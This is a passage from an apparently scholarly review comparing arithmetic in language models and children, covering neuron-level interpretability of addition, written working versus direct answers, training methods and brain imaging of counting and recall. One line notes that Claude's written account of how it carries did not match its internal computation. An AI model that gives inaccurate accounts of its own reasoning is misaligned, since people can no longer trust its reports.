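Feucht and colleagues looked more closely at the missing step, this time in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could have moved six places around that circle.

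The researchers showed this by patching activity between tasks. When they copied the result of 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The extra 100 makes sense because 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles. Even when the model named the wrong month, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of its mistakes arise when it converts the number into a month.

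The addition happens largely in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues located the directions in the residual stream that hold the sum after this layer. They then picked out the 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP) whose output overlaps most with those directions. The next table shows the model's accuracy when they changed only layer 18.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 set to zero | The 28 reversed in sign |
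|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Months, up to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

Removing these 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by about 70 percentage points, while removing all the others in the layer lowers it by about 8. Most of the new errors in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods.

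The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response to the sum rises and falls with that group's period, and the group changes the model's activity on the circle with the same period. The researchers did not select the neurons for periodicity, so this pattern is good evidence that the neurons form an organized system.

Each group's result depends on the combined output of its neurons rather than on any single neuron. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on the circle, and its activation sets the arrow's length and whether it points forward or backward. For 18+4, the arrows of the period-5 neurons add up to one that points to roughly 144°, the angle in the first table. *A Geometric Calculator*, by the company Goodfire, describes the groups as solving separate parts of the problem that together make up the full addition.

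Under both readings, the model adds up many partial contributions on every prompt rather than choosing one method for 18+4 and another for 6+8. The readings differ on whether those contributions follow one mathematical scheme.

Each neuron in Llama also multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and the identity for adding angles requires multiplication. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. This multiplication could be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. But on ordinary sums, both readings depend on both numbers, so the calculation is harder to trace.

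All the other layers kept working in these experiments, including the later ones where Nikankin and colleagues found hundreds of important neurons per layer, so the study does not show that Llama adds with 28 neurons alone. Some of the neurons in those later layers could still act as separate heuristics.

### The odd and even neurons

Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They push the model's activity in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbors, which the circle of 2 is best at excluding. For example, it moved from 22 to 21 and 23.

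The same neurons could easily be counted as part of a bag of heuristics and labeled "odd answer" and "even answer". The second label would be slightly wrong, because that neuron doesn't respond when two odd numbers make an even sum, as in 3+5. Some other part of the model has to handle those sums.

### One group of neurons for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues also argue that addition in language models is more organized than a bag of heuristics, but they divide the process by digit position. In Llama3-8B, they looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place, such as the units digits 7 and 1 in 347+231. They then replaced the activity of the units neurons on this problem with their activity on 261+512=773. If these neurons control only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

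This happened on 51% of prompts. The same experiment succeeded on 33% of prompts for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. In the larger Llama3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Even when the answer did not change, most of the probability that moved to other answers usually went to the one that differed only in the intended digit.

However, the groups are very large. On average, 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer studied belonged to at least one group. Baeumel and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the model handles digits partly separately, but they say much less than Feucht and colleagues about how it adds them.

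The two accounts overlap, because a number's last digit is its position on the circle of 10. They differ on carrying. Adding 4 to 18 on the circle of 100 means moving four places on to 22, with no separate carry, whereas a model that works out the tens digit separately has to add the 1 from 8+4.

Baeumel and colleagues avoided carries in their main experiments but tested them in a smaller one. They copied the activity for the units digit from 347+415=762 into 347+231=578. The probability of 572 rose more than that of 582, so the tens digit usually did not change too. They conclude that another mechanism handles carries. The result also seems to favor the account in which the model handles digits separately over the one in which it roughly estimates the whole sum, since 582 is closer to 578 than 572 is. But this is only one example, and both accounts predict the same answer for many other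 pairs of digits.

### Are the heuristics pieces of something larger?

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the heuristics in the bag are fragments of these digit groups. A neuron that responds to answers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 might be part of the units group, and one that responds to answers from 200 to 290 might help with the hundreds. They examined the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit in each of ten layers. They found a neuron for even answers in the units group and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They inspected plots by eye and call the analysis preliminary.

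The comparison in the next table is an inference from the results of Kantamneni and Tegmark, the results of Feucht and colleagues, and the examples that Nikankin and colleagues give for Llama3-8B. The inference is needed because neither of the first two groups matches heuristics to circles one by one.

| Heuristic | Possible counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Even answers | Circle of 2 | Well, as the odd and even neurons show |
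| Answers ending in 8 | Circle of 10 | Well |
| Answers with a 6 in the tens place | Part of the circle of 100 | Fairly well, since 60–69, 160–169 and 260–269 share positions |
| Answers from 150 to 180 | Part of the circle of 100 | Poorly, unless the neuron also responds to 50–80 and 250–280 |
| Answers divisible by 8 | None of the six periods | Poorly |
| Two identical numbers, as in 75−75 | None | Poorly |

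The poor matches don't refute the idea of one addition algorithm, because all three come from subtraction, which may work differently. The range neuron might also combine a circle with the helix's straight line, which distinguishes 150 from 50. But circles alone wouldn't explain these neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use the Fourier features described in Zhou and colleagues' study, but call this "only a partial view", because many other features, and heuristics that build on Fourier features, also contribute. Their paper came out before the work on the Clock and the 28 neurons, so it doesn't cover that evidence. Naganna and colleagues, whose study of heuristics came out two months after the 28-neuron paper, mention geometric accounts as an alternative but do not test them against the bag of heuristics.

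*Convergent Evolution* found Fourier structure in every kind of language model it examined, but a model can represent a number on a circle without adding by rotation. Circles alone therefore do not settle whether the neurons carry out one addition algorithm.

### What would separate the two readings

A stronger test would remove everything from the neurons' activity except the waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) did this with small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on a clock face. The networks could still solve the problems with only the average of the MLP's activity and five waves, or Fourier components, but they could not solve them without those components.

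In Llama, researchers could replace the activity of every important neuron in the later layers with the best-fitting waves for the six periods. If accuracy stayed close to normal, this would strongly support a single algorithm based on circles. If accuracy fell sharply, and restoring the part of the range neurons' activity that the waves missed mainly fixed sums in those neurons' ranges, separate heuristics would be the better explanation. The 75% that Kantamneni and Tegmark obtained with fitted waves in GPT-J falls between these two outcomes, and the loss could come from an imperfect fit or from real heuristics.

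Researchers could also change the answer that the circles represent. If later layers read the sum from the circles, turning all six from 22 to 23 should make the model answer 23, whichever two numbers are in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues tried something similar and could usually steer the model to the number they chose. But they made the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and it still largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". If the same change worked reliably at normal strength, it would be hard to argue that the neurons are a loose collection of rules. If it still failed after researchers made it in the later layers too, the model would have to be getting a substantial part of its answer from something other than the circles.

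## When language models write out the steps and when they answer directly

In the experiments on Llama and Claude, the models answered sums directly. A model can also write out intermediate steps first, which gives it a slow method alongside the fast one. This is the closest language models come to a child's choice between recalling an answer and counting. For the comparison to hold, a model should use the slow method mainly on sums it can't do with the fast one, and practice with the slow method should improve the fast one.

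### 348+256 both ways

If Llama3-8B answers 348+256 directly, it produces 604 as a single token in one forward pass. A model with one token per digit has to produce the 6 first, and the 6 depends on every column. The hundreds add up to 5 and the tens to 9, but 8+6 carries a 1 into the tens, which then carry a 1 into the hundreds and make the first digit 6 instead of 5.

A model that writes out the steps can start from the right, as children do on paper.

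| What the model writes | What it has to work out | What it can read in its own text |
|---|---|---|
| 8+6=14, write 4, carry 1 | 8+6 | nothing yet |
| 4+5+1=10, write 0, carry 1 | 4+5+1 | the first carry |
| 3+2+1=6 | 3+2+1 | the second carry |
| 604 | nothing new | all three digits |

Each row takes several forward passes, but no pass has to do more than a very small sum. The model must still use its fast method for these small sums, because the text doesn't show how to get from 8+6 to 14. Written working is more like decomposition than counting, because it relies on easier sums that the model can already do.

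The written steps do not always describe what happens inside the network, as Claude's inaccurate account of carrying showed. They can still affect the answer, because the model takes them as input on every later pass.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows how little each step of an addition can require. A small model takes a picture of one column, containing a carry and two digits, and outputs the result in one forward pass. An ordinary program moves on to the next column. The carry is either blank or 1, and each digit is blank or 0 to 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. Mohsenvand proved that a model that gets all 242 right will add numbers of any length correctly, and then checked that this model gets them all right. No finite test can give the same guarantee for a model that also takes its earlier steps as input, as language models normally do.

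### Longer working on harder sums

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared how long people took to solve seven kinds of reasoning problem with how many tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. The model wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. MIT News reports that arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both people and models.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave 168 arithmetic problems, half in digits and half in words, to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the length of the models' working with the solution times of 60 people. They contrasted subtraction with addition, problems that need a carry with problems that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit ones. Testing each contrast across both models, both formats and three effort settings gave 48 comparisons, and the models wrote more on the harder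 problems in 47 of them.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because adding three numbers takes more words than adding two. The result for carries is more informative. People were reliably slower when a problem in digits needed a carry, but not when the problem was in words, and the larger model's working showed the same difference. However, a model that writes "carry 1" uses extra tokens whether or not the step is hard for it.

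Critics cited by Hu and Wang object that these models write at length even about 2+2, which suggests that they are wordy by habit. Hu and Wang reply that the written steps may have a minimum length and still get longer as problems get harder.

Longer working also doesn't necessarily mean a change of method. A child who uses the min strategy on every problem still takes longer on 5+5 than on 9+1. To find something like a child's choice of strategy, researchers need models that sometimes answer without writing out the steps.

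### Who decides whether the model reasons

Users of many models can turn a thinking mode on or off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one Qwen model both ways without changing its weights. The model's accuracy was 77.1% with thinking on and 53.0% with it off, and it used an average of 8,728 and 1,943 tokens, respectively. An answer of almost 2,000 tokens can contain many written steps, so the model may still write out its steps with thinking off.

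Other models let the user set a level of effort. Hu and Wang found that this setting made almost no difference to how much the two models they tested wrote about arithmetic, and they conclude that it works as an upper limit. The setting can matter more on harder material. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 answered difficult science questions, raising the effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased hidden reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%.

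Developers can also train a model to choose when to write out the steps. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes the usual method. The model first learns to answer both with and without extended reasoning, and is then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that guide its choice between the two. The model learns to choose, but the developers supply the two modes, much as Siegler's programmers supplied retrieval and counting.

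One model trained to choose whether to use a thinking mode behaves rather like the children in Siegler's studies, who mostly recall the answers to easy sums. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports that the model skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It used thinking more often on the harder problems in that set, and still more often on problems from the AIME, a more difficult competition. It was also more accurate when it skipped thinking, but it mostly did so on easy problems, so this doesn't mean that thinking made it less accurate.

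Skipping thinking on easy problems seems sensible. *DyCon* (2026) found that switching thinking off did much less harm on grade-school word problems than on hard ones.

### Is low confidence the trigger?

In Siegler and Shrager's simulation, a child recalls an answer and compares it with her confidence criterion. A language model that chooses at the start whether to write out the steps can't make this comparison because it doesn't have an answer yet. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats this early choice as a harder version of deciding when to stop reasoning, which a model can do based on the steps it has already written.

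*Think in Blocks* (2025) describes a design in which a small model answers first and checks its answer, then passes the problem to a more powerful model for longer reasoning if its confidence is low. This is close to a confidence criterion, except that one model gives the fast answer and another does the slow reasoning.

There is only indirect evidence that low confidence makes an ordinary reasoning model write more. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems. The models used more tokens on their wrong attempts, while people spent less time on theirs. The models might use more tokens because they are unsure and keep writing, or because they make a mistake early and then spend a long time trying to repair it.

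This should be testable on simple sums. Researchers could first force a model to answer in one pass and record the probability it gives to its best answer. They could then let it choose whether to write out steps. If low confidence is the trigger, the model should write out steps for the sums where that probability was low, even among sums of the same length with the same number of carries.

### Exact arithmetic in current models

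Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". Every model became much less accurate without code as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

The first kind is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three, and these numbers have no incomplete group at the end.

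The second kind is the "close carry" error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Answering 504 to 348+256 would be an example. Bie and colleagues found that models seem to make these errors independently in each such column. If a model errs with probability $p$ on each of $n$ close carries, it gets them all right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

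About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a 50-digit sum has about ten close carries. A model that gets each one right 98% of the time would avoid close-carry errors in only 82% of such sums.

Newer models do far better when they reason before answering. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave several models 100 sums and 120 multiplications, with reasoning set to "high" for the three leading models.

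| Model | Sums, 10–100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products, 2–20 digits (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three leading models made mistakes only on sums of 300 digits or more. The smallest model did worse with thinking on because, on every problem it failed, it reached its 32,768-token limit before answering.

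Models can also do arithmetic by running code. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro do this, it usually added the numbers with a few lines of Python and was much more accurate. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reliance on such tools increasingly draws attention away from research on models' own arithmetic.

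### Removing the written steps bit by bit

In Siegler's theory, counting trains a child's recall. A language model in ordinary use doesn't learn this way, because writing out steps leaves its weights unchanged. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) makes this point about a task in which models weighed up sequences of letters. Thinking helped, but the models had to repeat the count every time. Over repeated games with feedback in the prompt, their direct answers became more confident but less accurate.

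Training can, however, teach a model to answer quickly where it once worked slowly through the steps. In "implicit chain-of-thought" training, a model first learns from examples with all the steps written out, and researchers then delete the steps a few at a time. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, illustrate the format with 12×34. The next table shows a simplified version of the process.

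| Stage | Working in the training example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 + 360 (408) | 408 |
| 2 | 360 (408) | 408 |
| 3 | (408) | 408 |
| 4 | none | 408 |

The 48 is 12×4, the 360 is 12×30, and the number in brackets is the running total. By the last stage, the model has to produce the answer from the problem alone.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers using 80,800 worked examples, removing eight tokens of the working after each pass through the examples. They trained an identical network on the same problems without any working. On new problems, the first network got 100% right and the second about 1%. A twelve-layer network did no better than the second.

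The network trained without steps learned the digits at both ends of the answer but not the ones in the middle. Counting columns from the right, starting at zero, the products that belong in column $k$ add up to

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers. For 12×34 this gives 2×4 = 8 in the first column, 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 in the next and 1×3 = 3 in the last. After carrying, the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the last digit of the answer depends on one product, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten, because products further right can send carries into its column.

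Bai and colleagues examined how the successful network multiplies without the written steps. Attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for each digit of the answer.

The network was trained on about 0.1% of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so it had not memorized the answers. It had learned to carry out the steps internally. This is closer to the fast, unnoticed counting that the Geneva group proposes for adults than to a child counting out 3+5 until she can recall 8.

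Researchers shorten the working for all problems at the same rate, whether or not the network can manage without it, while a child can recall 2+1 long before she stops counting on 3+5. The written steps in the training examples are also always correct, whereas a child learns from her own counting, including her mistakes. The Small Math Model, which trains on the results of its own finger-counting, is closer to children in both respects.

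Written steps may not be necessary. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network without them but also trained it to predict each column's total, including the carry, and it reached 99% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. With the products laid out on a grid, each step needs only nearby digits, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

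### Teaching transformers with human methods

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to see whether methods that help people also help networks. They divided addition into subtasks: adding the two digits in a column, using a carry, and passing a carry on to the next column. The networks learned the simpler subtasks first.

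Qiu and colleagues compare this order with human learning, but almost any learner would show it, because a network can't use a carry correctly until it can add the two digits the carry goes with.

They then tried three changes on five-digit multiplication and long division. They reversed the digits of the answer, which lets the network start from the right, as people do when they multiply on paper. They also had the network write out steps, which correspond to a person's working, and added layers, which are meant to correspond to greater mental capacity.

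| Change to the basic network | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Reversed digits | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Reversed digits and more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| Written steps and more layers | 99.3% | 100% |

Reversing the digits helped deeper networks multiply but made them worse at division, which people work out from the left. This matches human practice, but the reason may be the arithmetic itself, since any system that produces one digit at a time will do better if it can produce each digit as soon as it has the information for it. Qiu and colleagues collected no data from people, so their suggestion that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners goes well beyond their results.

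Qiu and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Bai and colleagues, who found that adding layers didn't help even though their network wrote the digits in reverse. The amount of training data might explain the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their network on up to 320,000 random problems, about four times as many as Bai and colleagues used. If so, the written steps helped Bai and colleagues' network learn from fewer examples, but a network with enough examples could also learn to multiply without the steps.

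Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, borrowed GASING, a teaching method that the Indonesian physicist Yohanes Surya introduced. Children using it calculate from left to right and correct earlier digits as they go. For 348+256, a child starts with 3+2=5 and 4+5=9, which makes 59. Then 8+6=14, so she writes the 4 and adds 1 to the 9. That makes 10, so the 9 becomes 0, the 5 becomes 6, and the answer is 604. The method suits language models because they also write from left to right.

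The researchers wrote out the steps of this procedure in Indonesian and trained a model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 examples. The problems used numbers of up to three digits and were split equally among the four operations. The trained model solved more than 80% of 10,000 new problems. It mastered addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division, although the researchers had not presented them in that order.

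The model learned the procedure before it could do the small sums involved. Even early in training, blocking its access to an earlier step did more harm when the procedure needed that step than when the step was irrelevant. But the model still got many of the sums wrong, and these errors carried through to the answer. Its accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60% as it got more of the sums right.

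Lumbantobing and Situngkir call this later ability "mental arithmetic", because the model produces the small results without writing out how it got them. This is only partly like what children do. A child who has memorized 8+6 can stop counting altogether, but this model still writes out the procedure around the small results it recalls.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from GASING. The researchers compared their model with larger general-purpose models, some of which it beat. To test the teaching method itself, they would need to train the same network on the usual right-to-left procedure with the same number of examples.

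### Word problems and the missing carry effect

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (2024), an earlier study, compared models with children more directly. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues divided solving a word problem into understanding the text, planning the solution and doing the arithmetic. For each part, they wrote 500 pairs of problems that differed in one feature that makes problems harder for children. They ran 23 tests per feature on models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, some answering directly and some writing out steps.

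The first feature was misleading wording. If Alice has 5 apples, "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" is harder for children than "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice", because "more" suggests addition when the problem requires subtraction. Such wording reliably lowered accuracy in 20 of the 23 tests. Writing out steps often widened the gap. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, got 90% right with the helpful wording and 72% with the misleading wording. Most models, like children, also had more trouble comparing two people's amounts than following one person who gains or loses something.

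The third feature, whether the sum needed a carry, made a reliable difference in only one of the 23 tests. Opedal and colleagues concluded that models resemble children in understanding and planning but not in doing the calculation. They thought the similarities most likely arose because models learn from text by people who prefer the easier kinds of problem.

The conclusion about carries was less secure than the other two. GPT-4 Turbo got 99.6% right with and without carries, which left almost no room for a difference. When answering directly, the four smaller Llama 2 models were each about 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate on problems with carries. Opedal and colleagues set a strict threshold because they ran many tests, and this may have hidden a modest effect.

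Later work has found that carries do affect many models. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), the larger Qwen2.5 models' errors were more concentrated on problems with carries than the smaller models' errors were. Hu and Wang's larger model wrote more when a sum written in digits needed a carry. But the number of carries doesn't determine how hard a sum is. Dalton found that some sums with long chains of carries were easier for Olmo-3-7B to work out in writing than more varied sums with shorter chains.

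Other human-like errors seem to be disappearing. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests of biased reasoning on the latest commercial models and did not find the mistakes that earlier studies had reported. The paper suggests that the models may recognize the tests from their training data.

Carries can cause trouble for both children and models, but perhaps for different reasons. Psychologists partly attribute children's difficulty to the effort of keeping the carried 1 in mind, which a child has to do whether a column adds up to 10 or to 15. The models that Bie and colleagues tested made far more errors when a column added up to around 9 or 10. That makes sense for a system that writes the leftmost digit first, because a column that adds up to 15 always carries, while one that adds up to 9, like the tens in 348+256, carries only if it receives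 a 1 from the right.

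## Whether a network holds whole procedures and switches between them

The main objection to contrasting children's strategies with the heuristics in language models is that the two are described at different levels. A strategy is a procedure that researchers see in a child's behavior, while a heuristic neuron is a small part inside a network. When a child solves 9+2 by counting on, a vast number of her neurons act together, and none of them does the sum alone. If researchers could trace every neuron in her brain, they might describe her counting as the combined effect of many small contributions too. Both children and models could then use one method at a time, with many neurons contributing to each method at once.

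The objection shows that a strategy should not be compared with a single neuron. But neurons that act together can be organized in different ways. They might form several complete procedures, only one of which produces the answer to a given problem, or the same parts might contribute to every answer. Researchers can look for either arrangement in a brain or a network.

### Neurons, pathways and written methods as strategies

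Siegler and Jenkins define a strategy as a procedure that serves a goal and that the person does not have to use. A child who can add only by counting-all has a procedure but not a strategy, because she has no alternative. For a candidate strategy in a network, one can ask whether it leads all the way to an answer and whether the network has another way to reach that answer.

| Candidate | Does it produce a whole answer? | Does the network have an alternative to it? |
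|---|---|---|
| A neuron in Llama that favors even answers | No, since half of all numbers are even | No, other neurons add to its effect but don't replace it |
| Claude's path for the last digit of a sum | No, only one digit | No, the path for the size runs alongside it |
| Adding column by column in writing | Yes | Yes, the model can often answer directly |

Llama's neuron for identical numbers is the closest of its neurons to a strategy, because it can produce the answer 0 to 75−75 by itself. It would fully count as a strategy if Llama could also get 0 using its other neurons and sometimes did.

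A child may use different strategies for the same sum at different times, but a network's forward pass with the same weights and prompt gives the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A model that answers directly can therefore use different methods only for different problems, or for the same problem in different contexts. The method can vary more when the model writes out its working, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and a small early difference in wording can lead to a different method.

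### Counting and recall in children's brains

Brain imaging allows a fairer comparison because it measures activity inside the child's brain, much as researchers measure activity inside a network. Most of these studies use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It can show whether patterns of activity differ between counting and recall, though it can't distinguish individual neurons.

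Peters and De Smedt, in *Arithmetic in the developing brain*, describe a 2011 study by Cho and colleagues of 19 "retrievers" and 17 "counters" aged seven to nine. Before scanning the children's brains, the researchers asked them how they solved additions and grouped them by the method they used on more than 60% of the problems. The two groups had different patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories. Their patterns also differed in several other regions, including the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top of the brain that is active whenever people calculate.

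The study compared different children, though, not different sums by the same child. A child classed as a retriever could still have used counting on almost 40% of the problems, and the groups may have differed in more than their methods. Sorting each person's problems by reported method, as Siegler did with solution times, avoids this. *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex* reports that the upper parietal lobes, including the intraparietal sulcus, were more active for problems people said they had solved by calculating. The left angular gyrus, lower in the parietal lobe, and parts of the temporal and frontal lobes were more active when people said they had retrieved the answer. Scans of children doing subtraction and multiplication have shown a similar division.

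The results suggest that calculation and recall are different processes. If calculation were only harder recall, it should increase activity, and no region should be more active during recall. However, activity in the angular gyrus also tends to drop during many kinds of demanding tasks, so part of the difference may still reflect effort.

In a 2014 study, Shaozheng Qin and colleagues followed children's shift from counting to recall. They scanned 28 children twice, at average ages of 8.2 and 9.4, along with 20 adolescents and 20 adults. By the second scan, the children recalled more answers and counted less. Activity had risen in the hippocampus and fallen in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes associated with working memory and effortful counting. Hippocampal activity rose in 23 of the 28 children.

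Stronger links between the hippocampus and other regions, including the frontal lobes, predicted which children would come to recall more answers, but the size of this rise did not. Adolescents and adults had less hippocampal activity than the older children, although they relied on recall even more. The hippocampus therefore seems to help establish arithmetic facts rather than store them permanently. *The two-network framework of number processing* likewise concludes that the network for these facts no longer includes the hippocampus once memory has consolidated them.

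In *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children*, children's brain activity decreased after arithmetic training but did not shift between regions. The researchers measured it with light and electrodes, which mostly pick up signals near the brain's surface, so they could easily have missed a change in the hippocampus. *Neurocognitive modeling of latent memory processes reveals reorganization of hippocampal-cortical circuits* did find changes there in children whose recall became more frequent and more efficient with training.

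Artemenko and Avcil (2026), in *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, did not find the often-reported shift from frontal to parietal activity with age in two-digit arithmetic. That fits the behavioral evidence, since people can't rely on memory for thousands of two-digit sums.

For very small sums, the brain may refine one procedure instead of replacing it. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, scanned 128 people from age eight to adulthood. They identified the regions that were more active for larger sums in eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count. If older people recall the answers instead, those regions should stop responding to the size of the sum. But when both numbers were 4 or less, part of the intraparietal sulcus responded more strongly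 to the size of the sum with age, even though larger sums slowed older participants less. This response did not increase with age when either number was 5 or more.

The result indirectly supports the Geneva group's theory that adults count very quickly on these sums. The intraparietal sulcus also seems to represent the size of numbers, so its response could grow without counting. But an explanation based on number size would have to account for why the increase stopped at 4.

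### Switching in the middle of a problem

In the statistical model that Mistry and colleagues fitted to children's answers, a child can switch strategies within a single problem. She first tries to recall the answer. If she has none by a certain "switching time", she either keeps trying or changes to counting or decomposition. When the researchers retested 30 of the 105 children one to two years later, the children had become more efficient at recall and switched sooner, but their mix of strategies had not reliably changed.

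In Stanford Medicine's *New research sheds light on how children's brains memorize facts* (2014), a researcher asks whether the hippocampus provides a less reliable "scaffold" for learning facts in children with mathematical disabilities. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* has since applied the switching model to children with dyscalculia, a severe and lasting difficulty with arithmetic. These children took longer to switch and adjusted their switching less to problem difficulty. Brain activity patterns predicted the model's estimates, and the hippocampus and intraparietal sulcus were among the most informative regions.

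This suggests that switching has a counterpart in the brain. But the statistical model assumes that recall comes first and that children can then switch, so a good fit doesn't rule out some overlap between the two processes.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can study whole procedures more exactly in small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that different networks learned different algorithms.

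In both algorithms, the network places each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplication. The newly discovered Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two positions. If neighboring numbers are an angle $w$ apart on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

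The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. The area around each line forms two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name. The factor in front depends on the difference between the numbers and determines how far the midpoint is from the center. The table shows this calculation for an ordinary clock, with 0 in place of 12 and $w$ = 30°.

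| Problem | Answer on the clock | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1 | 2 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8+6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 5+9 | 2 | 210° | 0.50 |
| 10+4 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 9+3 | 0 | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of one line, so a network can get the answer 2 from either. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, as are 9 and 3, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center. A network with only this circle can't determine the right answer for either pair.

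The two algorithms therefore produce different logits. For a possible answer $c$, they are

$$z_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$z_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 on every problem. The Pizza algorithm gives it a logit equal to the distance in the last column of the table.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithm in a network whose attention they had fixed to be the same for every input. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of problems right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs and the others can compensate.

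A similar network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention across many networks and found a sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. Many other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves instead of circles, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

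The Clock and the Pizza are both complete procedures, but they mostly occur in different networks, like two children who each know only one way to add. Zhong and colleagues think some networks may be hybrids, in which some circles follow the Clock and others the Pizza. Such a hybrid would add up the contributions of all its circles on every problem, so it would not switch between the two algorithms.

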